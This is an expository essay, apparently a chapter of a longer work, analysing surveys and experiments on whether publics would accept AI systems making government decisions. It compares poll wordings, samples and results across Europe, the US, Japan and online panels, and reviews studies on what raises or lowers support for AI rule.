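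Taking an undemocratic position lowered a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50.0 to 38.3 per cent. The loss was only 3.5 points in contests with the mixtures of party and policy that real elections usually offer. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1 per cent of respondents backed their own party's candidate if both candidates respected democratic rules, and 54.8 per cent did if their own candidate didn't, so about 13.1 per cent of the candidate's supporters defected. Voters punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than undemocratic positions.

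Graham and Svolik explain this without assuming that voters are indifferent to democracy. In their model, a voter loses something from a candidate whose policies are far from the voter's own, and loses something more if that candidate is undemocratic:

loss = a × (distance between voter and candidate)² + d × (1 if the candidate is undemocratic, 0 if not)

Here *a* is how much the voter cares about the policy and *d* is how much they care about democracy. Suppose *a* is 1, *d* is 20, and the voter is at 7 on a tax scale from 0 to 10. If the undemocratic candidate is at 7 and the democratic one is at 3, the voter loses 20 with the undemocratic candidate and 16 with the democrat, so they pick the democrat. If the candidates move apart, to 8 and 2, the losses become 21 and 25, and the same voter picks the undemocratic candidate. The voter cares about democracy as much as before, but the difference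 in policy loss between the two candidates has grown from 16 to 24.

Results from a real election were similar. On the eve of a 2017 special election in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Graham and Svolik compared absentee voters, who had already cast their ballots, with people who voted the next day. Only politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte by voting across party lines, and he won.

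The experiment suggests that voters might elect an AI government even if most of them don't like the idea. If a candidate promised both to hand the budget to an AI system and to cut taxes, voters who disliked the first promise might accept it to get the tax cut. This is an extrapolation, because the violations in the experiment were modest and of a kind American politicians had already tried. Voters might react more strongly to a plan to take the budget from parliament altogether.

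Some voters may not feel they are giving anything up when politicians bypass the courts and parliament. In a survey experiment in Germany, Wegscheider, Lefkofridi and Wagner (*Democratic lip service?*) found that people who think of democracy mainly as majority rule, or who hold illiberal views of it, were less likely to punish such politicians. They found only limited evidence that technocratic attitudes predicted who would tolerate this behavior.

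### From human rulers to AI

The wish for disinterested decision-makers carries over to AI most easily. An AI system has no salary and no relatives who could profit from its decisions, so it seems to lack the self-interest that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's respondents most disliked in politicians, though its owners may well have it. Dissatisfaction with the political system also carries over. According to Pew Research Center's *People Around the World Want Political Change*, majorities in 20 of 25 countries think their political system needs major changes or complete reform. In most of the 98 countries covered by Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026), respondents named better living standards and well-being as democracy's main purpose. Someone who values democracy for these benefits has some reason to consider an AI system that is said to provide more of them, although more than two-thirds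 of people worldwide also said that having democracy was very important. None of these surveys measured whether people who favour experts also favour AI.

Unlike a human expert, an AI system isn't a member of the community it would govern. An economist who sets the budget pays the taxes in it, may send children to the schools it funds, and has neighbours who can complain. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse thought people wanted officials who were empathetic as well as unbiased, and 74 per cent of Americans in the YouGov survey agreed that leaders from ordinary backgrounds better represent people like them. An AI system has no such background and doesn't have to live under its own decisions.

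Being an outsider can be an advantage, though. Medieval Italian cities often hired a chief magistrate, the podestà, from another city because a stranger had no ties to local factions. He usually served for a year or less, and the city examined his conduct before he could leave. His employers trusted him partly because he was an outsider and partly because he would soon be gone. An AI system that sets the budget indefinitely would also be an outsider, but it would not be leaving.

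The dispute over stealth democracy also leads to opposite predictions about how people would respond to an honest AI system that they believed had ended corruption. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, they would be glad to stop following politics. If Neblo and colleagues are right, many of them would now want to take part, but would find the system already making the decisions. Those people would be better served by software that caught rigged bids but let them choose what to build.

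## What people say when asked whether AI should govern

Pollsters have asked people directly about government by AI since at least 2019. In one poll, 51 per cent of Europeans liked the idea of giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. In another, only 3.7 per cent of participants wanted an AI to make decisions for their community. The questions and the groups polled were very different, so the figures mean little without the wording of each question.

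### A quarter of Europeans, then half

In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 European adults, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* About a quarter said they would rather have AI than politicians make decisions about governing their country. The share was about one in three in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Diego Rubio, who directed the university's Center for the Governance of Change, thought this probably reflected growing mistrust of politicians. Yet 70 per cent of respondents thought new technologies would do more harm than good over the next decade unless properly controlled.

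Two years later, the university found much more support with a different question. For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), researchers asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving "those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm", which would use their data "to maximise your interests". In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent strongly and 35 per cent somewhat. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 59 per cent in Italy, but only 31 per cent in the UK. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60 per cent of Americans were against. Over 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the idea, while most of those over 55 opposed it.

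The university's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, exaggerated this result. The question did not specify how many seats the algorithm would get, and people would keep the rest. An algorithm with ten seats in a parliament of 300 would have some delegated authority because its votes would be binding, but it could change the outcome only when the human members were almost evenly divided.

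A more basic problem is that the question also offered people a smaller parliament. Someone who thinks their country has too many politicians could say yes without particularly wanting an algorithm to make decisions. Suppose 25 of every 100 respondents wanted AI to make decisions, as in 2019, and another 26 wanted fewer MPs and didn't mind the algorithm. The poll would show 51 per cent in favour, although fewer than half of those people wanted AI in government. The question could also have understated support, because someone who liked the algorithm but wanted to keep every MP might have said no. But there are probably more people who said yes just to have fewer MPs, given how unpopular politicians are.

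In the same survey, only 30 per cent of Europeans chose an AI over a human to decide on their social welfare payments. It would be odd to trust an algorithm with the country's laws but not with your own benefits, so something else must have attracted people to the parliamentary proposal, probably the smaller parliament, the promise to maximise each person's interests, or both. Respondents also had no "don't know" option on that question, so people without a view had to lean one way or the other.

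The 2019 and 2021 polls don't show that European support for AI government doubled. British support hardly changed, from about one in three to 31 per cent, even though the question was different. The second poll also added Estonia, Poland and Sweden and dropped Ireland and Portugal. The claim that "over half of Europeans" were in favour is fragile too. The 51 per cent matches a simple average of nine national results, which counts Estonia as much as Germany, and weighting the countries by population lowers it to about 50. The survey reached 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows*. If the researchers divided that sample equally, each country had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of about six points. Germany's result of 46 per cent for and 54 against could then easily reflect an evenly split public.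 However, Pascal König's *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (2023) also found Germans sceptical overall about using AI in politics.

In 2024 the university asked about a more personal kind of delegation, and 34 per cent of young Europeans said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"*. Each person who did so would give the app one vote among millions, which is far less power than a seat in parliament.

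### American voters under 40

The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored a Rasmussen Reports poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The poll's headline, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, refers to a much more drastic proposal than the European one.

Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025) gives the exact wording. The pollster first told respondents that advances in AI had led some people to suggest a more influential role for it, and that "many Americans are unhappy" with how effective officials, agencies and politicians are. It then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support taking power from "most human lawmakers" and giving an advanced AI system authority over "the majority of public policy decisions".

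According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 20 per cent strongly supported the proposal and 21 per cent somewhat supported it, while 49 per cent opposed it and 10 per cent weren't sure. Opponents felt more strongly, with 34 per cent of the sample strongly opposed. Support was higher among men (46 per cent) than women (37 per cent). The Heartland Institute (2025), which described the proposal as theoretical, found that 55 per cent of self-described conservatives supported it.

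Putting the complaint about politicians just before a proposal to remove most of their power probably raised support for the proposal. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question starting from "If AI continues to improve", so its readers saw the proposal without the complaint. The question also left open whether the authority could be taken back, so the yes answers could include both voters who imagined a law that Congress could repeal the next year and voters who imagined a permanent transfer.

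Nearly as many respondents would go further. Thirty-six per cent would support revising the Constitution so that an AI system determined people's rights, including those to speech, religion and property. And 35 per cent would let an AI system control all of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. That is only six points below support for AI control of domestic policy, although the proposal would require China and Russia to hand over their armies. It seems more likely that many respondents were endorsing fewer war deaths, or answering quickly, without thinking about what the arrangement would involve, than that a third of young American voters really would accept it, though they may.

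Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre that co-ran the poll, called the results the beginning of "an AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans. He also gave a less alarming explanation, that many people think their institutions are too broken for an AI to make things worse. People who reason this way don't necessarily admire AI, and might change their minds if the institutions improved.

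American adults as a whole were much less supportive when the question left out the complaint. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) asked how big a role AI should play in various areas, including decisions about how to govern the country. Sixty per cent said it should have no role in those decisions, 23 per cent a small one and 4 per cent a big one. The 27 per cent who wanted some role may have wanted AI only to advise, since an adviser also plays a role in decisions. By contrast, about seven in ten thought AI should help search for financial crimes.

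People have mixed views on using AI to apply rules rather than make them. In a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 31 per cent of voters agreed that government should use AI to decide who qualifies for help such as food aid and unemployment assistance, and 55 per cent disagreed, according to The Hill's *Majority of voters don’t want government to make decisions using AI*. Nearly the same share of Europeans as the 31 per cent would let an AI decide on their welfare payments.

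### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public views on AI, runs regular online consultations called Global Dialogues. In each round, about a thousand people from around the world answer questions, and they can also propose ideas and vote on other people's. The ninth round, in 2026, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these participants, 67 per cent were under 35. The project warns that the result is not a nationally representative poll.

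Of these participants, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be made, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them. By far the most popular choice, at 49.7 per cent, was to make the decision themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues.

Most of the people who thought an AI could make better decisions than their representatives still preferred something else. Even if everyone in the 3.7 per cent who preferred AI also belonged to the 36.6 per cent who thought it could do better, they would make up only a tenth of that group.

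Participants mainly rejected having anybody else, human or AI, make their community's decisions. Only 8.4 per cent chose a human deciding on their behalf, which sounds a lot like ordinary representative government, and 3.7 per cent chose the AI. Among the small group willing to let anyone else decide, about three in ten therefore picked the AI. Deciding for yourself is mostly unrealistic for a national budget, but participants may have had a neighbourhood meeting in mind, where it is realistic.

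The project also asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. One widely endorsed reason for having humans decide was that they are "the ones affected". Still, about a third did not say "never" to AI setting the rules, roughly the same share as thought it could outdo their representatives.

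Support fell as the AI's task came closer to taking the participant's place. About 31 per cent were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments and 27 per cent with it representing those arguments, but only 9.5 per cent would let it attend a meeting in their place. While 38 per cent thought AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, 13.5 per cent would base new rules on the common ground it found.

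Some coverage blurred the difference between wanting AI to explain a decision, such as a council's budget, and wanting AI to make it. Participants preferred AI help to human help with decisions about spending local taxes, by 47.8 per cent to 28. Steve Hanley, in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), reacted to similar findings by asking whether people would really let an AI agent set tax policy, but later mentioned the 3.7 per cent.

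### Where the 58 per cent comes from

Another figure from the Global Dialogues, 58 per cent, makes public support for AI rule look much stronger, but the project has reported it for two different questions. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, says 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* says 58 per cent trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and gives 37 per cent as the figure for better decisions. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* also gives 58 per cent as the figure for trust.

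The 58 per cent figure almost certainly refers to trust in chatbots rather than to the belief that AI could make better decisions. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so, and 38 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives. The project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, gives similar figures of 56.6 per cent for trust in chatbots and 37 per cent for better decisions. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* puts the share for better decisions at 38 per cent in the sixth round and describes it as steady in every round, which is inconsistent with a jump to 58 per cent.

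If people rated chatbots and elected officials separately, finding that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot and 28 per cent trusted officials doesn't show that 58 per cent trust chatbots more. The share who trusted only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58 per cent, if nobody trusted both. Trusting a chatbot to act in your interests when it helps with a tenancy agreement also doesn't commit you to wanting it in charge of housing law.

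### How 51, 41, 37 and 3.7 per cent can all be correct

| Pollster and date | Respondents | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, January 2019 | 2,500 European adults | Would you prefer AI to politicians for important national decisions? | About 25% yes |
| IE University, 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Should parliament have fewer human members, with an algorithm in their seats? | 51% in favour in Europe, 75% in China, 40% in the US |
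| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | US adults | How big a role should AI have in decisions about governing the country? | 4% big, 23% small, 60% none |
| Rasmussen Reports for the Heartland Institute, October–November 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | If AI keeps improving, should it control most policy in place of most lawmakers? | 41% in favour, 49% against |
| Collective Intelligence Project, Round 9, 2026 | 1,103 online participants in 69 countries | Could AI make better decisions for you than your representatives? | 36.6% agreed |
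| Same round | Same panel | How would you most like community decisions to happen? | 3.7% AI decides, 49.7% AI helps |

A 30-year-old voter might think that politicians look after themselves, that an AI would do a better job, and that people would do best of all by deciding for themselves with an AI to explain the issues. She could honestly and consistently say yes to the algorithm in parliament, the Heartland proposal and the statement that AI could decide better, and then pick the AI that helps people decide when offered a choice of arrangements.

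A whole population can do the same. Suppose 100 people rank three options: deciding for themselves with help, letting an AI decide, and letting politicians decide.

- 4 people put the AI first.
- 8 people put politicians first and the AI last.
- 33 people put deciding for themselves first, the AI second and politicians last.
- 55 people put deciding for themselves first, politicians second and the AI last.

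If a pollster asks the 100 people for their favourite arrangement, 4 per cent choose the AI. If the pollster asks only whether the AI would be better than politicians, 37 per cent say yes, made up of the 4 people who ranked it first and the 33 who ranked it second. Nobody has changed their mind; the results differ because the second question leaves out the arrangement that 88 of the 100 people liked best.

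This matters for a real handover because a referendum usually has two options. If 20 of the 55 people in the last group became disgusted with their politicians and ranked them third, the AI would win such a vote by 57 to 43, even though it would still be the first choice of only 4 people in 100.

Discontent with politicians therefore accounts for much of the support in the higher figures. The 2021 European question included a cut in the number of politicians, the Heartland question began with complaints about them, and the 36.6 per cent comes from a direct comparison with them. Pew's question and the one that produced the 3.7 per cent don't mention politicians. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers on the 2021 survey, linked its result to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy and pointed out that few people know their MP. When asked what would most improve their belief in democracy,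 Europeans in that survey favoured a fairly conventional remedy, ranking an end to corruption first and a strong leader last.

The questions also differ in how much people have to imagine to answer them. The Heartland proposal applied only if AI continued to improve, and each respondent could decide how much improvement that meant. One might have pictured a somewhat better chatbot and another a system that never makes mistakes. A yes to such a question is a guess about what the respondent would support later, and giving it has no consequences for them. A real law would name a particular system with known faults and take effect on a set date. Some people still refuse when asked to imagine a better AI, including the 65.8 per cent who said they would never let a more accurate AI set the rules.

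The samples also skew young. The Heartland poll left out everyone over 39, and two-thirds of the Round 9 participants were under 35. If two in five American adults are under 40, and older Americans back the Heartland proposal at half the rate of the young, support among all adults would be about 29 per cent, not 41. People who sign up for online research may also be more comfortable with AI than the general public. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on question framing, sampling methods and timing.

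None of this shows how many percentage points each difference accounts for. The complaint about officials could have added two points to the 41 per cent, or twenty. Rasmussen could have measured its effect by reading the complaint to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

Americans remained worried about AI in 2026. In September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The same month, over half of US voters opposed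 companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These results seem to conflict with 41 per cent of young voters wanting an AI to run most public policy. The Quinnipiac and Heartland polls covered different age groups almost a year apart, and opinion could have changed in between, but some people probably hold both views. If 73 per cent of voters under 40 were also worried about human survival, at least 14 per cent of them would have to be both worried and in favour of the Heartland proposal, because 73 and 41 add up to 114. A person can think that AI is dangerous but the present government is worse, or that a properly controlled AI would govern well but nobody is controlling it properly now.

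Distrust of AI companies may be a bigger obstacle. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Agnew reports that 56.6 per cent of people in the Global Dialogues trusted AI chatbots but only 34.6 per cent trusted AI companies. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), based on a poll of 1,000 adults in May, found that 62.7 per cent thought wealthy investors and big corporations benefited most from AI.

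The questions about AI rule refer to "an algorithm", "an advanced AI system" or just "AI", without naming an owner. A real system would have a developer, and somebody would have to maintain it and decide when to update it. Support might drop sharply if a pollster named the company. It might recover if the government built the system itself, although many people attracted to AI rule don't trust the government either. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. For the larger group, who controlled an AI government would presumably matter more than how clever the AI was.

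Many people also feel that they have no influence over AI or politics. In the Verasight poll, 78.4 per cent of Americans felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. In Round 9 of the Global Dialogues, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. Many of these people don't think they have a voice in government, so warning them that AI rule would take it away may not persuade them. They may be more interested in a way to get it back. Among the Global Dialogues participants, 77.2 per cent said that a personal AI report explaining what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to join in.

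## What raises and lowers support for AI in government

Opinion polls show how many people say they would accept an AI government, but rarely show why. Some surveys get closer to the reasons by also recording what respondents believe about democracy, trust and technology, so researchers can compare people who would accept AI rule with people who wouldn't. In experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of how AI would be used in government and compare their reactions. Both methods find less support for AI that decides than for AI that assists. They also cast doubt on the popular idea that people want AI rule because they are fed up with politicians.

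### Who would let AI decide

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) compared two parliamentary democracies, the UK and Japan, using online surveys from November 2024 with 990 and 2,117 complete responses respectively. They asked respondents to think about the next few years and rate two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The first was AI helping parliamentarians take better decisions, which is assistance. The second was AI or robots taking decisions for politicians, which is roughly delegation, although the question left open whether anyone could take the task back.

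Support for AI assistance averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan, both below the midpoint of 3. Support for AI deciding averaged 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five British respondents gave AI deciding the lowest score, so the rest must have averaged about 3, which is only neutral. This makes it more likely that many of the 31 per cent of Britons who liked the idea of an algorithm in parliament in 2021 mainly wanted a smaller parliament. But AI assistance was also unpopular in the UK, where almost half of respondents gave it the lowest score.

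Pickering and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how support varies with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The table gives the results of their fullest models, which also account for people's general attitudes to AI. "No clear link" means the estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Characteristic | UK: AI assists | UK: AI decides | Japan: AI assists | Japan: AI decides |
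|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being older | No clear link | Less support | Less support | Less support |
| Being a woman | No clear link | No clear link | Less support | Less support |
| Having a degree | No clear link | Less support | No clear link | Less support |
| Trusting the government | More support | No clear link | More support | More support |
| Being on the political right | More support | More support | No clear link | No clear link |
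| Being scared of AI | Less support | Less support | Less support | Less support |
| Thinking AI has many benefits | More support | More support | More support | More support |

British graduates seem to like AI as an adviser but not as a decision-maker. Before the models took attitudes to AI into account, graduates were 0.29 points more favourable to AI assistance than other people, but in the full model they were 0.16 points less favourable to AI making decisions.

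In both countries, people who were more afraid of AI were less supportive of letting it decide. Each extra point on a 1-to-7 rating of the statement "AI scares me" went with 0.08 points less support. That adds up to 0.48 points between the least and most frightened people, which is a lot in the UK, where average support was only 0.40 points above the minimum. Even so, all the characteristics together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in support, and most of the rest comes from things the survey didn't measure.

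Pickering and colleagues make two claims that go further than their results. Their estimates for ideology in Japan are close to zero, yet they write that support there is higher on the left and suggest that Japanese conservatives may see AI as a threat to social harmony. They also call trust in institutions a powerful influence on support, although British people who trusted the government were no more willing than anyone else to let AI decide.

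### A "whatever works" view of democracy

König found very little sign in Germany that people who like rule by experts also tend to support rule by AI. A link might seem natural because both are meant to find the best answer from the evidence.

*Populismus versus majoritärer Relativismus* (König, 2022), a companion paper on the same survey, dates the fieldwork to August 2021. König recruited 1,115 people and kept 925 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. Respondents rated six uses of AI that gave it increasing authority, from routine office tasks, through advising ministries and members of parliament, to taking decisions for politicians and standing for election. Only the routine office tasks scored above the midpoint on average. For the last two uses combined, one person in ten scored at or above the midpoint.

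König also measured five ideas of what democracy should be:

- Liberal democrats value open disagreement and the chance to keep challenging decisions.
- Populists believe the people have one true will, which politics should carry out.
- Technocrats want experts to find the best policies.
- "Post-democrats" would leave professional politicians to get on with governing and not be bothered.
- "Majoritarian relativists" don't believe in a true popular will, and think politics should simply follow whatever mood the majority is in.

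When AI only did office work or gave advice, people's ideas of democracy hardly affected their support. People who were optimistic about AI in general supported these uses, and most others didn't. When AI replaced politicians, optimism mattered less than half as much, and ideas of democracy began to matter. Liberal democrats and populists were less willing to accept AI decisions, while post-democrats and majoritarian relativists were more willing. Technocrats were neither more nor less willing.

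König suggests that people who favour expert rule have human experts in mind. That is plausible, but the measure of technocratic views was the weakest of the five. A weak positive link also appeared when König used only one of the measure's three statements, or a particular pair of them. It is safer to say that the link is small than that it doesn't exist.

The link with majoritarian relativism is much stronger. In the companion paper, each extra point on that scale roughly doubled the odds of accepting AI in politicians' place. If 10 per cent of one group accept it, about 19 per cent of an otherwise identical group scoring one point higher would accept it.

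Populists and majoritarian relativists both want politics to give the people what they want, but they disagree about AI. Populists want rulers to express the will of the people, which a detached machine does poorly. Relativists care only about the result, so they don't mind whether a person or a machine delivers it. The European poll of 2021 asked people about an algorithm that would use their data to maximise their interests, which is close to a relativist's ideal government. That wording may have attracted people who would have rejected an algorithm presented as knowing the common good.

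### Does distrust of politicians drive support?

The usual explanation for support for AI rule is that people have lost faith in politicians. The pollsters gave this explanation for the European results in both 2019 and 2021. If they are right, the people who trust politicians least should support AI rule most.

In Japan, by contrast, people who trusted the government were slightly more willing to let AI decide. In the UK, trust in government made no difference. In Germany, König used three measures of discontent: a feeling that politicians don't represent people like oneself, low trust in institutions such as parliament and the courts, and dissatisfaction with how democracy works. When the model included all three, only dissatisfaction with democracy was linked to greater acceptance of AI replacing politicians, and the link was weak. Low institutional trust had a similar effect when König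 left the other two out. In the companion paper, which sorted people into those who accepted AI decisions and those who didn't, none of the three had a clear effect.

Those measures did detect discontent, since low institutional trust and dissatisfaction with democracy both predicted an intention to vote for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party. Discontented Germans could express their anger by voting for the AfD, and mostly did not turn to AI.

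One reason may be that people who trust one thing tend to trust others. In Japan, people who trusted other people in general were also more favourable to AI assisting politicians, and perhaps to AI making decisions too. Suppose Aiko rates the trustworthiness of both politicians and AI at 2 out of 10, while Kenji rates politicians at 5 and AI at 6. Kenji prefers the AI, although he trusts politicians far more than Aiko does. His preference depends on the gap between his two scores, and a survey that measures only trust in politicians can't show this gap. Another reason is that the government would probably buy, install and supervise the AI. People who don't trust ministers to spend the housing money may not trust them to choose the software that spends it.

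Still, the polls with the highest support for AI rule either criticised politicians or proposed having fewer of them. This can be true even if people who distrust politicians are no more likely than others to support AI rule. Suppose 80 voters out of 100 distrust politicians and 20 trust them, and 20 per cent of each group would accept AI rule. Mentioning corruption just before the question might raise acceptance to 30 per cent in both groups. Ten more people would then accept AI rule, but the two groups would still be equally likely to accept it. So discontent with politicians could help a campaign for AI government even though it is a poor guide to who would support one.

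The surveys in Japan, the UK and Germany only compared people who already differed, and they can't show what would happen if trust fell.

### More democratic countries, less accepting publics

Differences between countries fit König's finding about liberal democrats. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI and thought it less trustworthy.

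The raw difference in acceptance is fairly large, about 0.67 points for every five points on the index. Adjusting for income, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI reduces it by about two-thirds, to about 0.23. The pattern barely changed when Kiss and Rosa-García used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so it doesn't arise simply because AI weakened democracy in the countries that embraced it.

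Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions get used to them and ask for fewer explanations, which is La Boétie's argument about habit applied to software. They also mention deference to authority and people's tendency to defend the system they live under. None of these explanations comes from the survey itself. Another possible explanation is that people in authoritarian countries may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, even in an online questionnaire.

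The survey asked about AI in general, not AI in government, and someone can like a translation app without wanting AI to set taxes. Forty-seven countries is also a small sample for a model with eleven variables. The study therefore gives only indirect support to the idea that living in a democracy makes people warier of AI rule.

### One budget, three ways of deciding it

Surveys like these compare people who differ in countless ways. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, instead changed the decision-maker and kept everything else as similar as possible. In April 2019, they gave 572 volunteers from a German research panel a short text about the European Union's annual budget of €160 billion, with a pie chart of how the money was divided. The pie chart was the same for everyone, but the text described one of three procedures:

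- **Politicians:** The European Commission drafts the budget, and the member governments and the European Parliament debate, negotiate and adapt it.
- **AI only:** An AI system works out the "optimal" division within a few hours. The EU's Court of Auditors checks it, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign it.
- **Hybrid:** The AI system makes the same calculation, but the Commission, the governments and the Parliament then debate and adapt the result.

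Participants rated the procedure on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they rated whether people like them could take part and have an influence. The politicians averaged only 1.90. The hybrid scored 0.26 points below the politicians, and the AI-only procedure scored 0.49 points below the politicians.

Participants rated throughput legitimacy by saying whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. The hybrid scored as well as the politicians, and the AI alone scored about a third of a point lower.

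Participants rated the AI alone lowest on output legitimacy, which here meant whether the process could achieve goals such as protecting the environment and making Europe more competitive. The politicians scored 3.37, the hybrid 3.29 and the AI alone 3.15. Starke and Lünich had expected the AI alone to score higher than the politicians, and the hybrid to score highest. Participants were also less willing to accept the AI's budget, although it was identical to the others.

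Good results may not win people over to AI government. Most people can't observe the quality of a budget directly, so they partly judge it by who made it. Over several years they might notice better roads or cleaner rivers, but they would still have to decide whether the AI deserved the credit.

The experiment doesn't show exactly why the hybrid did better than the AI-only procedure. The hybrid's budget went through elected politicians, public debate and people who could change it, and any one of these might have been enough. The AI-only procedure still included a human audit and two signatures, much like the minister who signs every plan without reading it. Participants were in effect giving lower ratings to a system where human approval was a formality, and one with no human involvement might have done even worse.

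The politicians also had an unfair advantage, because their procedure was the real one and the others were openly hypothetical. The sample wasn't representative, since almost 60 per cent of participants had been through higher education. The differences were statistically clear but modest.

### When people prefer the machine

König cites several studies in which people trusted AI at least as much as human experts on technical tasks, a reaction psychologists call algorithm appreciation. The opposite reaction, algorithm aversion, often appears after a mistake. A 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cited by Pickering and colleagues, found that people tended to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it performed very well overall.

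Aversion to algorithms can harm the people a service is meant to help. Suppose caseworkers refuse 5 per cent of valid housing applications and an algorithm refuses 2 per cent. Out of 10,000 valid applications, the caseworkers turn down 500 families and the algorithm turns down 200. If a newspaper prints the story of one of those 200 and the council brings back the caseworkers, 300 more families lose out. But it is sometimes rational to react strongly to a single error, because a tired caseworker's mistake may be a one-off, while an algorithm that misreads one widow's pension will probably misread every widow's pension in the same way.

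Safeguards might reassure people. In *Citizens’ acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking people in the UK about AI systems that process immigration visas and parking permits. They used a conjoint experiment, as Graham and Svolik did with their imaginary candidates, varying the systems' features at random to work out how much each one mattered.

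The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports that human involvement made AI systems more acceptable, but that low cost and accuracy mattered more. Participants worried about biased officials as well as biased software, and favoured AI where they thought officials had too much discretion. Pickering and colleagues add that transparency and an accessible way to appeal raised support, while the involvement of private companies lowered it.

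Human involvement seems to matter less here than in the EU budget experiment, probably because the tasks differ. A parking permit decision has a right answer, since the applicant either lives on the street or doesn't, so a machine only needs to be accurate. When people disagree about how much of a budget should go to farmers and how much to scientists, no right answer can settle it, and they want someone they can argue with or vote out. König found a similar pattern, in which optimism about the technology determined whether people accepted AI in government offices, while ideas of democracy mattered more once it replaced politicians. These studies differ in country, year and method, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

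It is also unclear how much human control people need before they feel comfortable. Starke and Lünich suggest that participants accepted the hybrid because politicians could modify or overrule the AI. They cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output even slightly. A small amount of control may therefore be enough to reassure the public, but the safeguard might not work in practice, because a power to amend that nobody ever uses might reassure people almost as well as a real one.

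Teaching people about AI may not change support for its use in government much. The University of Exeter reports that knowledge of AI made no difference to acceptance. In the UK and Japan, people who said they knew how AI could help them were more supportive of it in politics, but their answers probably reflect confidence and enthusiasm more than knowledge.

### Failure by success

Support could also fall as AI spreads through government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) predict a "failure by success", in which AI works well enough for governments to rely on it, and people then turn against it because of that reliance.

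Their reasoning comes from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about it. A family that hires a builder, for example, can't see the wiring behind the plaster, so the builder may cut corners. The family protects itself by inspecting the work, holding back the final payment or hiring someone else. Governments contain a chain of such relationships, in which voters rely on parliament, parliament on ministers and ministers on officials.

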